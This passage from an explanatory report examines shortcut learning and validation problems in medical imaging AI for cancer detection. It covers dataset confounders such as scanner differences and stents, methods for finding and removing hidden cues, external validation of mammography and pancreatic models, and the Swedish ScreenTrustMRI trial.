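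Skin cancer networks have responded to pen marks on the skin. Dermatologists often draw around a mole that worries them or place a ruler beside it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a trained network on images of lesions with and without pen marks. Mahmood and colleagues report that the network's estimated probability of cancer was significantly higher with the marks than without them. The comparison is convincing because only the ink changed. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, group ink circles and rulers with drains because all of them show what a clinician already suspected or did.

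That kind of shortcut is especially misleading in research on early detection, because a network that responds to a drain or a pen mark is recognising patients whose disease somebody has already noticed. The biopsy clips and skin markers on mammograms, described earlier in the studies from Seoul and of Mirai's encoder, are shortcuts of the same kind.

Shortcuts can also make software miss disease. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline skin lesions on photographs in which the lesion was nearly always in the middle. Such networks commonly add a border of zeros around the image, which provides information about how close a point is to the edge. The network learned to treat points near the edge as healthy skin and failed to outline lesions there. Training on randomly cropped images solved the problem. Researchers suspected that the zeros also contribute to Sybil's weaker response to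 malignant nodules at the edge of the lung.

Digitised tumour slides vary in colour and sharpness because laboratories cut and stain samples differently and scan them on different machines. If most of the cancers come from one laboratory, a network could recognise the laboratory instead of the tumour. The Swedish prostate study compared men whose biopsies came from the same years, which protects against changes in staining over time but not against differences between laboratories.

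### Cancers from New York, healthy pancreases from Maryland

Developers of networks that detect pancreatic cancer on CT have long relied on two public collections. One, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, has scans from 281 patients with pancreatic tumours. The other, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, has scans from about 80 people with a normal pancreas, 17 of them healthy kidney donors. Together they appear to provide a ready-made set of cancers and controls.

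The New York and NIH groups differ in much more than cancer. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the New York patients were scanned on General Electric machines and the NIH group on Philips and Siemens machines. The New York scans averaged 95 slices and the NIH scans 256. The delay between the contrast injection and the scan also differed by about 10 to 15 seconds.

Mahmood and colleagues, several of whom worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, tested what a network would learn from this mixture, using 82 scans from each collection. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turned each slice into a list of numbers, and a small second network turned those numbers into a probability of cancer. The team trained this system four times, each time on a different version of the scans.

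| Version of the scan | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas and tumour only, everything else removed | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas and tumour removed | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

To make the noise images, they subtracted each slice from the next, which cancelled out most of the anatomy, and discarded any patch that still contained an edge. They averaged the remaining patches into one uniform grey texture per slice. Nothing recognisable was left, but the system did better on these images than on images of the pancreas.

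The AUC of 0.97 without the pancreas is weaker evidence than the 0.98 on noise, because cutting out a pancreas with a tumour leaves a hole of a different shape, and a cancer patient may have other changes in the abdomen, such as a swollen bile duct. Neither can explain the result on noise, which must come largely from the scanners and their settings. The 0.82 on the pancreas alone is also doubtful, because the noise is present inside the pancreas too. Each fold had only about 17 test scans, so the values are imprecise, but an AUC near 1 on pure noise is too far from 0.5 to be chance.

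Some of the New York patients also had a visible sign of their diagnosis. A tumour in the head of the pancreas often blocks the bile duct, and doctors reopen it with a small tube called a stent. *A Dual-Task Synergy-Driven Generalization Framework for Pancreatic Cancer Segmentation in CT Scans* (2025) cites a count of 74 patients with stents among the 281. Another 65 had a type of cystic tumour, 36 had a neuroendocrine tumour, and the remaining 106 had ordinary pancreatic adenocarcinoma. A rule that flagged only stents would detect 26% of the patients and raise no false alarms among healthy kidney donors, but all of those patients would already be under treatment.

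Researchers knew about this danger early on. The team behind *Joint Shape Representation and Classification for Detecting PDAC* (2018) avoided the NIH scans because a classifier could score well just by checking the resolution. They instead used 300 normal scans and 136 cancers from the same machine. Suman, Patra and other Mayo Clinic researchers, including Mukherjee and Goenka of the REDMOD team, later examined the effect of stents in *Radiomics for Detection of Pancreas Adenocarcinoma on CT Scans*. An audit, *Quality gaps in public pancreas imaging datasets* (2021), warned that such faults lead to "profound errors in experiments".

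Combining the two collections only for testing is safer, but the results can still mislead. *Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Detection* (2021) describes a model trained on cancers and controls from one Dutch hospital, then tested on the 281 New York patients against the 80 NIH controls. The model could not have learned to tell the New York scans from the NIH scans. But all the cancers in the test came from General Electric machines, so if the model happens to give scans from those machines higher scores, for any reason, the AUC rises, and if it gives them lower scores, the AUC falls. The test cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the tumour. REDMOD's developers avoided this particular fault by using the NIH scans only to count false alarms.

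### A real signal that is not the disease

A radiologist can tell at once that something is wrong when a heat map highlights a stent or a pen mark, but nobody can make that judgement about a signal that people cannot see.

Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although human experts could not. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) report in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that the finding held across several kinds of medical image. Networks can also identify sex and race from brain scans on which clinicians cannot reliably find the relevant features. The signal is real, as it is for sex in photographs of the retina, since the networks identify these traits correctly in patients who were not in the training data.

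If one group of patients is more common among the cancer cases than among the controls, a network can score above chance by recognising that group, even on images that look normal to radiologists. The imbalance might reflect a true difference in risk, or just which hospital the patients went to.

A shortcut can more easily explain a weak result than a strong one. It must match the diagnosis almost perfectly to produce an AUC of 0.98, but a trait found in 60% of the cancer patients and 40% of the controls is enough to produce 0.60 if the network always recognises it. A gap of that size can easily arise by accident, from a difference between the groups in age, scanner or year. The AUCs for the Swedish mammograms taken five to six years before diagnosis were around 0.60.

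If early cancer changes anything on a scan that radiologists read as normal, it probably changes texture or brightness slightly. Scanner settings, slice thickness and the timing of contrast medium also alter texture and brightness, so their effects can overlap with those of cancer. Mahmood and colleagues' noise images contained only such differences.

Comparing a woman's two breasts helps rule out some shortcuts, because the technician images both on the same machine on the same day. The scanner therefore cannot explain why the Norwegian women's affected breasts scored higher than their other breasts four years before diagnosis. A shortcut could produce that gap only if it affected one breast, as a clip from an earlier biopsy would. REDMOD's score has no comparable check because a person has only one pancreas.

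However, a network can contain information about a trait without using it. Achara and colleagues cite work in which clinical models encoded patients' age or sex but did not always base their predictions on it. So the fact that networks can identify race from an X-ray does not prove that any particular cancer model uses race in its predictions.

### Looking for the cue

The simplest test is to calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, scanner and type of examination, or to build a test set in which the cue is equally common among cancers and controls. In the hospital example, either method would bring the AUC down to 0.5. A stricter test reverses the link, so that most cancers come from the hospital that previously supplied most controls. The hospital rule would then be wrong nine times out of ten. Kooi points out that splitting the data into groups often leaves too few cases in each,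 and that finding the right groups can take medical knowledge that developers lack.

Another method is to test whether the cue can be predicted. Tsue and colleagues ran two tests for each cue. They trained a network on the images to see whether the images contained the cue. They then gave a simple classifier only the numbers from the last stage of the cancer model to see how much information about the cue remained there. The classifier could identify the country with an AUC of 0.872 from the original model and 0.692 after balancing, so even the improved model retained some information about the country.

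Mahmood and colleagues covered the organ, a test that doesn't require guessing which cue the network uses. If the score still predicts cancer with the organ covered, something else in the image contributes. They recommend running the test during development, before paying for data from other hospitals. *Mask of Truth*, a more recent study of how models respond to unexpected parts of medical images, argues that most other methods investigate a single type of bias and need someone to have labelled it beforehand. But covering the organ can only expose cues outside it. A scanner's texture also appears within the pancreas, so the noise test is a useful addition.

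Researchers can compare heat maps across many images to find the ones where a model behaves unusually. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes several automated ways to do this, but cautions that unusual behaviour may be medically valid, so an expert usually has to inspect the result. An expert has little basis for judging a sign that no expert can see.

Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR to detect when a model relies on cues that people cannot see. It compares three models: the suspect model, a model trained for the same task on data balanced for the suspected trait (for example, sex), and a model that predicts the trait. For each model, the software ranks the regions of every test image by how much they contributed to the output, then takes each region's median rank across the test set. If the regions the suspect model relies on match those of the sex-predicting model more closely than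 the balanced model's do, the suspect model is probably using sex as a shortcut.

The team tried this on chest X-rays and brain scans, and reports that the correlations tracked how strongly sex was associated with the disease in the training data. Dampening the regions the method identified reduced the accuracy gap for the group on which the model performed worst. But the method requires someone to suspect the trait and have it on record for each patient. A region can also contain both the disease and the cue. If a pancreas model responded to scanner texture inside the gland, a map of important regions would correctly point to the gland without showing whether the model had used the texture or signs of cancer.

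### Taking the cue away

Developers can erase a cue if it is a visible object. Lin and colleagues did this with fetal ultrasound images, on which operators place text and measuring crosses. A network trained on the marked images outlined organs less accurately when the marks were removed. Its outlines also changed as an operator added marks to a frozen picture. For the fetal head, the outlines before and after the marks were added overlapped by 89% on average, compared with 98% after training on images with the marks erased.

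The texture a scanner leaves in an image cannot be painted over in the same way. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods for such cases. In their main medical test, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The team selected the training images so that 95% showed either healthy women or men with fluid, and the other 5% broke this pattern. In a second test, networks had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, on retinal scans. Here, an artificial filter that imitated a difference in image acquisition was correlated with the disease.

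Rebalancing shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often, so that sex no longer predicts the diagnosis in training. In adversarial training, an opposing network helps keep the cue out of the main network's internal representation of the image. This method helped keep the type of mammography machine out of Mirai's representation.

Feature separation splits those internal numbers into two parts. The network has to predict the disease from the part z₁ and the cue from the part z₂, and training minimises

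L = L_cls + λD(z₁, z₂)

where L_cls is the error in both predictions, D measures how much the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily that counts. If D is zero, z₁ contains nothing that would help to predict the cue from z₂. Müller and Berens tried different versions of D. Distance correlation checks whether images that lie far apart in z₁ also lie far apart in z₂. Mutual information, which a further network estimates, measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other.

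The table gives AUCs for the disease. In the reversed test sets, 95% of the images broke the training pattern.

| Method | Chest X-rays, original test set | Chest X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
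| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Without a countermeasure, the network did slightly worse than guessing when the pattern reversed, because it was largely detecting sex. Rebalancing, the simplest remedy, recovered nearly all the lost performance on the X-rays. Adversarial training did well on the retinal scans but was much less effective on the X-rays, so it may not work as well elsewhere as it did with Mirai.

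Rebalancing also removed less of the cue than its AUC would lead one to expect. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex 67% of the time from the part of the network meant for the disease, compared with 85% without any remedy, 52% with mutual information and 50% by guessing. A model that retains the cue might use it again if developers later retrain it on skewed data.

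Developers can easily pass over these methods, as an earlier version of the benchmark shows. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) also tested their networks on held-back X-rays with the same skew as the training data, as most developers do. The untreated network had an AUC of 0.985 and the one trained with mutual information 0.938, so a developer going by that test would have chosen the untreated one. On the reversed set, the untreated network's AUC fell to 0.458, while that of the network trained with mutual information fell only to 0.877.

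It is unclear how far this applies to early cancer. Fluid around the lungs is easy to see, and the shortcut in the benchmark was strong. In the team's simple trial on handwritten digits, the remedies made no substantial difference until the pattern held in more than about 85% of the training images. Digits are easy to recognise, so a network gains little from a weak shortcut. The sign of a cancer years before diagnosis is so faint that a network could learn a much weaker shortcut instead, and no benchmark has yet tested that situation.

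Removing a cue can also make a model worse at predicting cancer. Age affects the texture of the pancreas and the breast, and older people get more cancer, so a model forced to ignore age predicts less well who will develop the disease. But it gives a better test of whether the model has found anything beyond age. Age is therefore worth keeping when the aim is to choose people for screening, but not when it is to show that the software detects early tumours.

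All of these remedies need a label for the cue. Tsue and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cover only cues with a few known values, such as two scanner models, while a network may use a cue that nobody has recorded. Collecting cancers and controls in the same way also reduces the risk from unrecorded cues, but using a single hospital isn't enough to achieve this. Mahmood and colleagues tested their system on 116 further patients, all scanned on the same type of machine. The 58 without cancer had come for an examination of the urinary tract and the 58 with cancer for a scan timed to show the pancreas, so the reason for the scan still differed between the two groups.

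## Results on other scanners and in other hospitals

A network that relies on a shortcut often does badly on images from another hospital, so researchers treat a test elsewhere, called external validation, as the main check on a promising result. In some of these tests, the developers choose the second hospital and the cases. In stricter ones, a separate team runs the finished software without the developers' involvement.

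### Four kinds of test

| Test patients | Errors the test can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A held-back part of the development data | Overfitting | Shortcuts, which are as common in the held-back images as in the training images |
| Later patients at the same hospital | Changes in machines, software or patients over time | Dependence on that hospital's machines and procedures |
| Patients at other hospitals | Dependence on one hospital | Shortcuts that the hospitals have in common, and choices the developers made after seeing the results |
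| Patients chosen by independent researchers, with the model and cut-off fixed in advance | A favourable choice of cases, model version or cut-off | Shortcuts that the hospitals have in common |

Even the strictest test can miss a shortcut that works in every hospital. A network that recognised scans timed to show the pancreas, as in the last of Mahmood and colleagues' tests, would do well wherever doctors order such scans because they suspect pancreatic cancer. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the rule based only on the hospital had an AUC of 0.90. A rule based only on the type of scan would have an AUC of 0.90 in every hospital if nine out of ten patients with cancer and one out of ten controls had the pancreas scan in each.

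Checking whether a system flags the right location can reveal problems that testing it at a new hospital misses. Google's engineers did this when they tested their mammography system in Britain, to see whether it found the right region or relied on spurious correlations (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). This check isn't possible with REDMOD, and its outside tests measured only false alarms.

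A lower AUC at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The new patients may have smaller tumours or a longer time between scan and diagnosis.

### The same patient in training and test

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development. In the simplest case, the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, as may have happened in Lehman's study of Mirai's scores over six years. A network that has memorised a woman's breast pattern can score her test mammogram correctly without learning anything that applies to other women.

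To avoid testing a model on patients it was trained on, developers assign all of a patient's images to the same set. Mirai's developers did this for an earlier model, described in *A Deep Learning Mammography-based Model for Improved Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*. They had 88,994 mammograms from 39,571 women and put 81% of the examinations in the training set. If they had split the examinations at random, and a woman with three examinations had one in the test set, there would have been a 96% chance (1 − 0.19²) that at least one of her other two was in the training set.

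Developers can also cause leakage by using the test patients to choose features or a cut-off, as may have happened with Mayo Clinic's 2022 pancreas model. The test then no longer measures performance on new people. Testing at another hospital removes most leakage, unless the same patients attend both.

### Four risk models on British mammograms

Most studies of AI in breast screening test one algorithm at one site with one manufacturer's machine, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. An exception is *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, published in March 2026. Joshua Rothwell, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere ran four risk models (Mirai, iCAD's ProFound AI Risk, ScreenPoint's Transpara Risk and a Google model) on 112,621 mammograms that radiologists in the British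 screening programme had read as normal.

The mammograms date from April 2014 to March 2017. Those from Cambridge and Huntingdon were taken on Philips machines, and those from Norfolk and Norwich on GE machines. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women developed breast cancer. Of these cancers, 396 were interval cancers, and the other 829 were found at or after the next screening, which in Britain comes after three years.

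The companies had no access to the images or to the computer that ran the models. In return for their taking part, the researchers agreed to keep the models anonymous, so the paper calls the models DL-1 to DL-4. The table gives their AUCs.

| | DL-1 | DL-2 | DL-3 | DL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, both sites | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Interval cancers, Philips machines | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
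| Interval cancers, GE machines | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Later cancers, both sites | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Three of the models did about equally well on both makes of machine. DL-3 did worse on the Philips images, and it was the only model with a statistically significant difference between the sites for all cancers combined. Each site used only one make, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the machine from that of the local women or radiologists. But a difference between the women would probably have affected the other three models too, so the machine is the more likely cause.

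All four models had higher AUCs for interval cancers than for later ones, although for DL-3 the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the models may partly be picking up signs that radiologists overlooked at screening. They did not have radiologists review the old images, so the study doesn't show how many of those signs were visible.

The models also flagged different women. Many of the cancers that one model caught were missed by the other three, so a hospital's choice of software would affect which women's cancers were detected.

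Some women got no score because the team excluded 17% of the original 136,901 mammograms, mostly because the examination did not consist of exactly the four standard views. Radiographers take extra images when a breast is too large to fit in one, and none of the models can process those examinations. The study also does not show how well the models would work on machines from Hologic and Siemens, two other major manufacturers.

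The researchers flagged the women with the highest scores instead of applying a cut-off fixed in advance, which would have been a stricter test. When they flagged the top 4%, a recall rate that the British programme considers acceptable, DL-1 found 241 of the 1,225 cancers (19.7%) and DL-3 found 128 (10.4%). About one in 19 of the women DL-1 flagged developed cancer within five years, compared with about one in 35 of those DL-3 flagged.

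### Mirai on largely the same women

Just over four months earlier, the Cambridge group had published a test of Mirai alone, *Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025). It covered 134,217 women with a normal screening mammogram, 524 of whom developed an interval cancer. Mirai's AUC was 0.72 for cancers within one year and 0.67 for cancers within both two and three years. The 20% of women with the highest scores included 222 of the 524 who developed an interval cancer (42.4%).

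This is about twice the 20% that a random choice would include. Still, 26,843 women would have had extra imaging to reach the 222 who developed an interval cancer, or one in 121. Gilbert said that recalling a fifth of the women screened in Britain each year would mean giving 440,000 people contrast-enhanced mammography or MRI, according to RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* (2025). At the study's rate, about 3,600 of them would develop an interval cancer, and extra imaging could find only the cancers already present when it was done. In an accompanying editorial, the Yale radiologist Liane Philpotts noted that even this generous cut-off caught fewer than half of the cancers, according to Allegretto's *Mirai shows promise for detecting interval breast cancers*.

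*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that earlier tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan gave Mirai concordance indices, a measure similar to the AUC, of 0.76 to 0.81. Mirai's original evaluation also counted cancers that radiologists found straight after the mammogram, which are easier to predict, so the lower British figures do not show that it failed to transfer.

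The two British studies almost certainly have overlapping cohorts, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The Mirai study used mammograms from January 2014 to December 2016, and 33 of those 36 months fall within the other study's period. Both studies cover two British sites, one with mainly Philips machines and the other with GE machines, and they share nine of ten authors. The numbers of women and cancers differ at least partly because the studies had different inclusion rules. For example, the Mirai study excluded women whose cancer was found at the next screening.

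The overlap also gives a strong hint about the masked names. The table shows the percentage of interval cancers among the women with the highest scores in each study.

| Women with the highest scores | DL-1 | DL-2 | DL-3 | DL-4 | Mirai, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 12.9 | 11.4 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 30.1 | 27.8 | 14.6 | 22.2 | 14.5 |
| Top 10% | 42.2 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 26.1 |
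| Top 20% | 59.3 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 47.7 | 42.4 |

Mirai's results are within one percentage point of DL-3's in every row and far from the other models'. DL-3 is therefore probably Mirai, although the researchers have not said so. If it is, the 42% that made headlines in 2025 came from the weakest of the four models, and the best would have found 59% with the same number of recalls.

The results by machine also fit this reading. In the Mirai study, the two- and three-year AUCs were higher at the site with GE machines, and so was DL-3's AUC. *DL Risk Scores Flag Interval Cancers in Breast Screening* suggests that this may be because Mirai was trained on Hologic images, which may resemble GE's more than Philips's. ProFound AI Risk and Transpara Risk were trained on images from several makes of machine. The step in Mirai's training that hid the type of machine covered only the machines in its training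 data.

### A cut-off set on one machine

A model can have the same AUC at a new hospital even though its cut-off no longer flags the intended share of women. Suppose that scores on the old machine are normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for healthy women and 1 for women who will develop cancer. A cut-off of 1.28 flags 10% of the healthy women and 39% of those who will develop cancer. The hospital then buys a machine whose images raise every score by 0.5. The same cut-off now flags 22% of the healthy women and 59% of those who will develop cancer. False alarms have more than doubled, but the AUC is still 0.76 because the order of the scores has not changed.

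Using both machines at once causes a different problem. If equal numbers of women go to each and the hospital flags the top 10% of all scores, it will flag about 6% of the healthy women on the old machine and 14% of those on the new one. Two women with identical breasts could then get different advice because they were scanned on different machines.

Risk models need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 3 in 100 of the women given a 3% risk develop cancer. A shift in scores also makes these percentages inaccurate. The American guideline that recommends considering MRI above a five-year risk of 1.7% depends on 1.7% meaning the same risk on every machine.

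Small differences in how staff take the image can change the software's scores. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested a combination of the best models from an earlier competition on 28,278 screening mammograms. For each standard deviation of extra X-ray exposure, the software's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' did not change measurably. Pressing the breast harder lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no clear effect on the software's. So radiologists may not notice conditions that make the software less reliable.

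Google's researchers tested their system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services and set its cut-off separately at each service, according to Xi and Golden. The results therefore don't show how well the system would work without local adjustment. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect the women's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that they had to adjust the cut-off again because the new images differed from the old ones.

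A hospital can set its own cut-off by running the model on its stored images and finding the score that flags the share of patients the hospital can follow up. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes how another team did this with Mirai before using it on new patients. The team scored 114,229 local mammograms from 2006 to 2023 and set the cut-off at the top 10%. The sample has to be large, because with only 1,000 mammograms, a cut-off meant to flag 10% could easily flag anywhere from 8% to 12%.

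Adjusting the cut-off corrects the number of flags but can't improve how the model ranks scans. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a 2026 comparison across four countries, the models' AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when researchers moved them to new populations and machines. At a specificity of 95%, sensitivity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. Because specificity was the same before and after, a better cut-off could not have recovered the lost sensitivity.

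### A nationwide test of pancreatic radiomics

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of pancreatic cancer with two- and three-dimensional radiomic analysis*, developed a radiomics model at National Taiwan University Hospital with scans from 546 patients with pancreatic cancer and 733 people with a normal pancreas. They then tested it on 671 patients with pancreatic cancer, using scans that Taiwan's national health insurance collects from hospitals throughout the country. The insurance covers 99.8% of the population.

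The software outlines the pancreas automatically and analyzes it in two ways. One set of decision trees uses 1,183 measurements of the whole gland. A second set scores small overlapping squares on each slice, and the software records the size of the largest suspicious area. A formula combines the two results into a probability.

At the cut-off chosen during development, the model had a sensitivity of 91.8%, a specificity of 82.2% and an AUC of 0.947. It detected 98.5% of tumours larger than 4 cm but only 70.7% (65 of 92) of those smaller than 2 cm. The scans were those taken closest to each patient's diagnosis, so the test did not measure how well the model detects cancer years before diagnosis. The researchers had no radiologists' reports for the national scans, so they could not tell which tumours a radiologist would have missed.

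The cancers in the test set came from all over Taiwan, but 733 of the 806 people with a normal pancreas came from the hospital where the team had developed the model. They were different people from the 733 used in development. The other 73 were kidney and liver donors in the national database, and specificity on the donors alone was 79.2% (95% confidence interval 68% to 88%). The sensitivity is therefore evidence from other hospitals, while the specificity comes mostly from held-back patients at the development hospital. The AUC combines these cancers and controls, the kind of mixture that produced the AUC paradox in mammography.

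Another weakness is that the patients with cancer were older than the controls, averaging 64.6 years against 54.2 in the development data. If ages in each group were roughly normally distributed, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.70. Chang and colleagues drew most of the test controls at random from the same pool as the development controls, so a similar age gap probably helped the model in the test.

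Some patients from the university hospital could also have been in both the development data and the national test set, which could inflate the measured sensitivity. The development cancers were diagnosed between 2005 and 2019, and the national ones between January 2018 and July 2019. Chang and colleagues do not mention removing such patients in the main text. The effect would be small, though. If the hospital's 546 patients were spread evenly over the 15 years, about 58 were diagnosed in the shared period. Even if all 58 were in the test set and the model flagged every one, its sensitivity on the other 613 would still be about 91%.

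Chang and colleagues call their test set the most rigorous ever used for CT radiomics in pancreatic cancer. That is fair for the cancer cases, which came from ordinary practice across a whole country. The test would have been stronger if the controls had come from the same hospitals as the cancer cases and been matched to them by age.

### Grading the radiomics studies

The Taiwanese test was unusual in extending beyond the original hospital. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Radiomics in the Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer* (Renjifo-Correa, Fanni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies published between 2019 and 2024. All ten used existing scans, only three included external validation, and only two used scans taken before the diagnosis. The studies that compared cancer patients with healthy controls reported accuracy from 86.5% to 99.2%.

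The reviewers graded each study with METRICS, a 30-item scoring tool that includes how researchers outlined the organ, processed the images and tested the model. Three studies were of moderate quality (52% to 57% of the possible score), five were good (64% to 69%) and two were excellent (83% and 86%).

Seven studies were graded good or excellent, but only three had external validation, so at least four earned their grade without a test at another hospital. The two raters also disagreed on 104 of 336 ratings (31%), which a third reviewer settled. Renjifo-Correa and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on how reproducible the scores are. A high score means the researchers followed good practice, which makes a result more credible but doesn't show that it would hold up elsewhere.

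### What the checklists require

Three recent checklists cover much of what these studies leave out. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for researchers who develop or test prediction models, including risk models such as Mirai. Under this checklist, they should explain how they divided the data between development and testing, and how the two sets differ in setting, patients and outcomes. They should report calibration as well as AUC, explain how they chose any cut-off, and examine how performance varies between hospitals.

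STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as those of PANDA. An international group developed it from an older standard (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It has 40 items, including 14 new ones for AI and four revised ones (*AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*). One item kept from the older standard covers whether researchers fixed the cut-off in advance or chose it after seeing the data. A revised item covers what the test is for and where it would fit into doctors' existing work, which matters for a model that might be used either to detect a tumour now or to select people for closer follow-up.

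PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging published studies. It has separate questions for how researchers built a model and how they tested it, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A study that took its cancer cases from one hospital and its controls from another should do badly on participants and data sources. The Taiwanese test would raise the same concern to a lesser degree.

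## Trials and records from screening programmes

In most of the studies described so far, nobody acted on the AI score. Hospitals in Ningbo and elsewhere have acted on scores, but without a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. A randomised trial provides that comparison group by assigning the extra test at random.

ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, comes closest to testing whether software can find cancers on mammograms that radiologists read as normal. The software scored mammograms after these normal readings, and half of the women who had high scores and agreed to take part were offered an MRI. The main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026.

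### Three models in one score

The software, AISmartDensity, combines three neural networks. Salim, Liu and colleagues describe them in their first report on the trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024).

| Model | What its developers trained it to do | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Pick out women who would be diagnosed within five years, from images of women without current cancer | Tissue in which cancer is more likely to develop |
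| Masking | Rank normal mammograms by how difficult radiologists found them | Tissue that could hide a tumour |
| Cancer signs | Tell images with a current cancer from normal ones | Something that looks like a tumour |

The three outputs have different scales, so the software first standardises each score s as z = (s − m)/d, where m is the average score and d the standard deviation. It then averages the three and adjusts for age. The cancer signs score also includes the output of Lunit's detection model, which researchers tested in Norway and Seoul.

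Because the score is an average, a woman can cross the cut-off without any sign of a tumour if her risk and masking scores are high enough. The developers used old images to set the cut-off so that it would flag the top 8%.

Liu, Sorkhei and colleagues (2024), in *Use of an AI Score Combining Cancer Signs, Masking, and Risk*, had tested the tool on stored mammograms before the trial results came out. The 8% of examinations with the highest scores included 33% of the cancers that doctors found in the next three years, compared with 13% for the best measure of breast density. According to the full paper, reprinted in Strand's *Forskningsrapport* (2026), the top 8% included 39% of the future low-grade cancers but only 16% of the more aggressive high-grade ones, no more than a density measure caught.

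Most of the women the tool selected in the trial would not have qualified for extra imaging on the basis of breast density, the usual reason for offering it. Only 17% of the women with high scores were in the densest of the four standard categories, and about three quarters were in the second densest.

### What the MRI scans found

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each one. The trial excluded women whom the radiologists recalled and those already under surveillance for high risk. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to April 2023. The hospital invited 3,821 women with high scores, and 1,315 (34%) accepted. The trial randomly assigned 663 of them to an MRI scan and 652 to normal screening. In the MRI group, 559 had the scan, usually within three months of the mammogram.

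Radiologists saw something that needed follow-up in 95 of the 559 women (17%). Doctors took biopsies from 71 of them and found cancer in 36, a rate of 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 46.8 to 88.1). The rate was 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. Fredrik Strand, who leads the Swedish project, describes the difference as finding one cancer for every 15 women scanned instead of one for every 60.

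Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram, so 1,000 scans would cost as much as 10,000 mammograms. At the usual Swedish rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those 10,000 would find about 50. Finding a cancer by MRI in this group would therefore cost about the same as by ordinary screening. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of biopsies and follow-up scans.

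Two radiologists had judged all the affected breasts normal a few months earlier. Surgeons removed 35 of the tumours, and 30 were invasive, meaning the cancer had grown into the surrounding tissue. The median diameter was 13 mm. In 13 women the disease extended over more than 20 mm, and in three it had reached the lymph nodes.

An ordinary mammogram two years later might have caught some of these 36 cancers in time, and others might never have caused trouble, so finding them does not by itself show that the MRI scans did any good. The comparison group was there to help determine whether they did.

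### Delayed cancers over 27 months

The team followed both groups for 27 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Cancers counted as delayed if they were interval cancers, had an invasive part larger than 15 mm, or had spread to the lymph nodes. The rates in the table come from Hall (2026), *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, and Gudmundsson (2026), *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, a summary based on Karolinska's own announcement. The number of cancers in each group is calculated from these rates.

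| | High score, offered MRI | High score, no MRI | Lower score, not randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 663 | 652 | 55,255 |
| Delayed cancers per 1,000 | 4.8 | 26.1 | Just under 3 |
| Delayed cancers, approximate number | 3 | 17 | 160 |

The MRI group had less than a fifth as many delayed cancers, and Strand said the team had not expected such a dramatic effect. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because it is based on about 20 cancers. A rough calculation from these counts suggests the true reduction could be from 40% to 95%. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah lists a target of 2,500 participants, nearly twice as many as took part.

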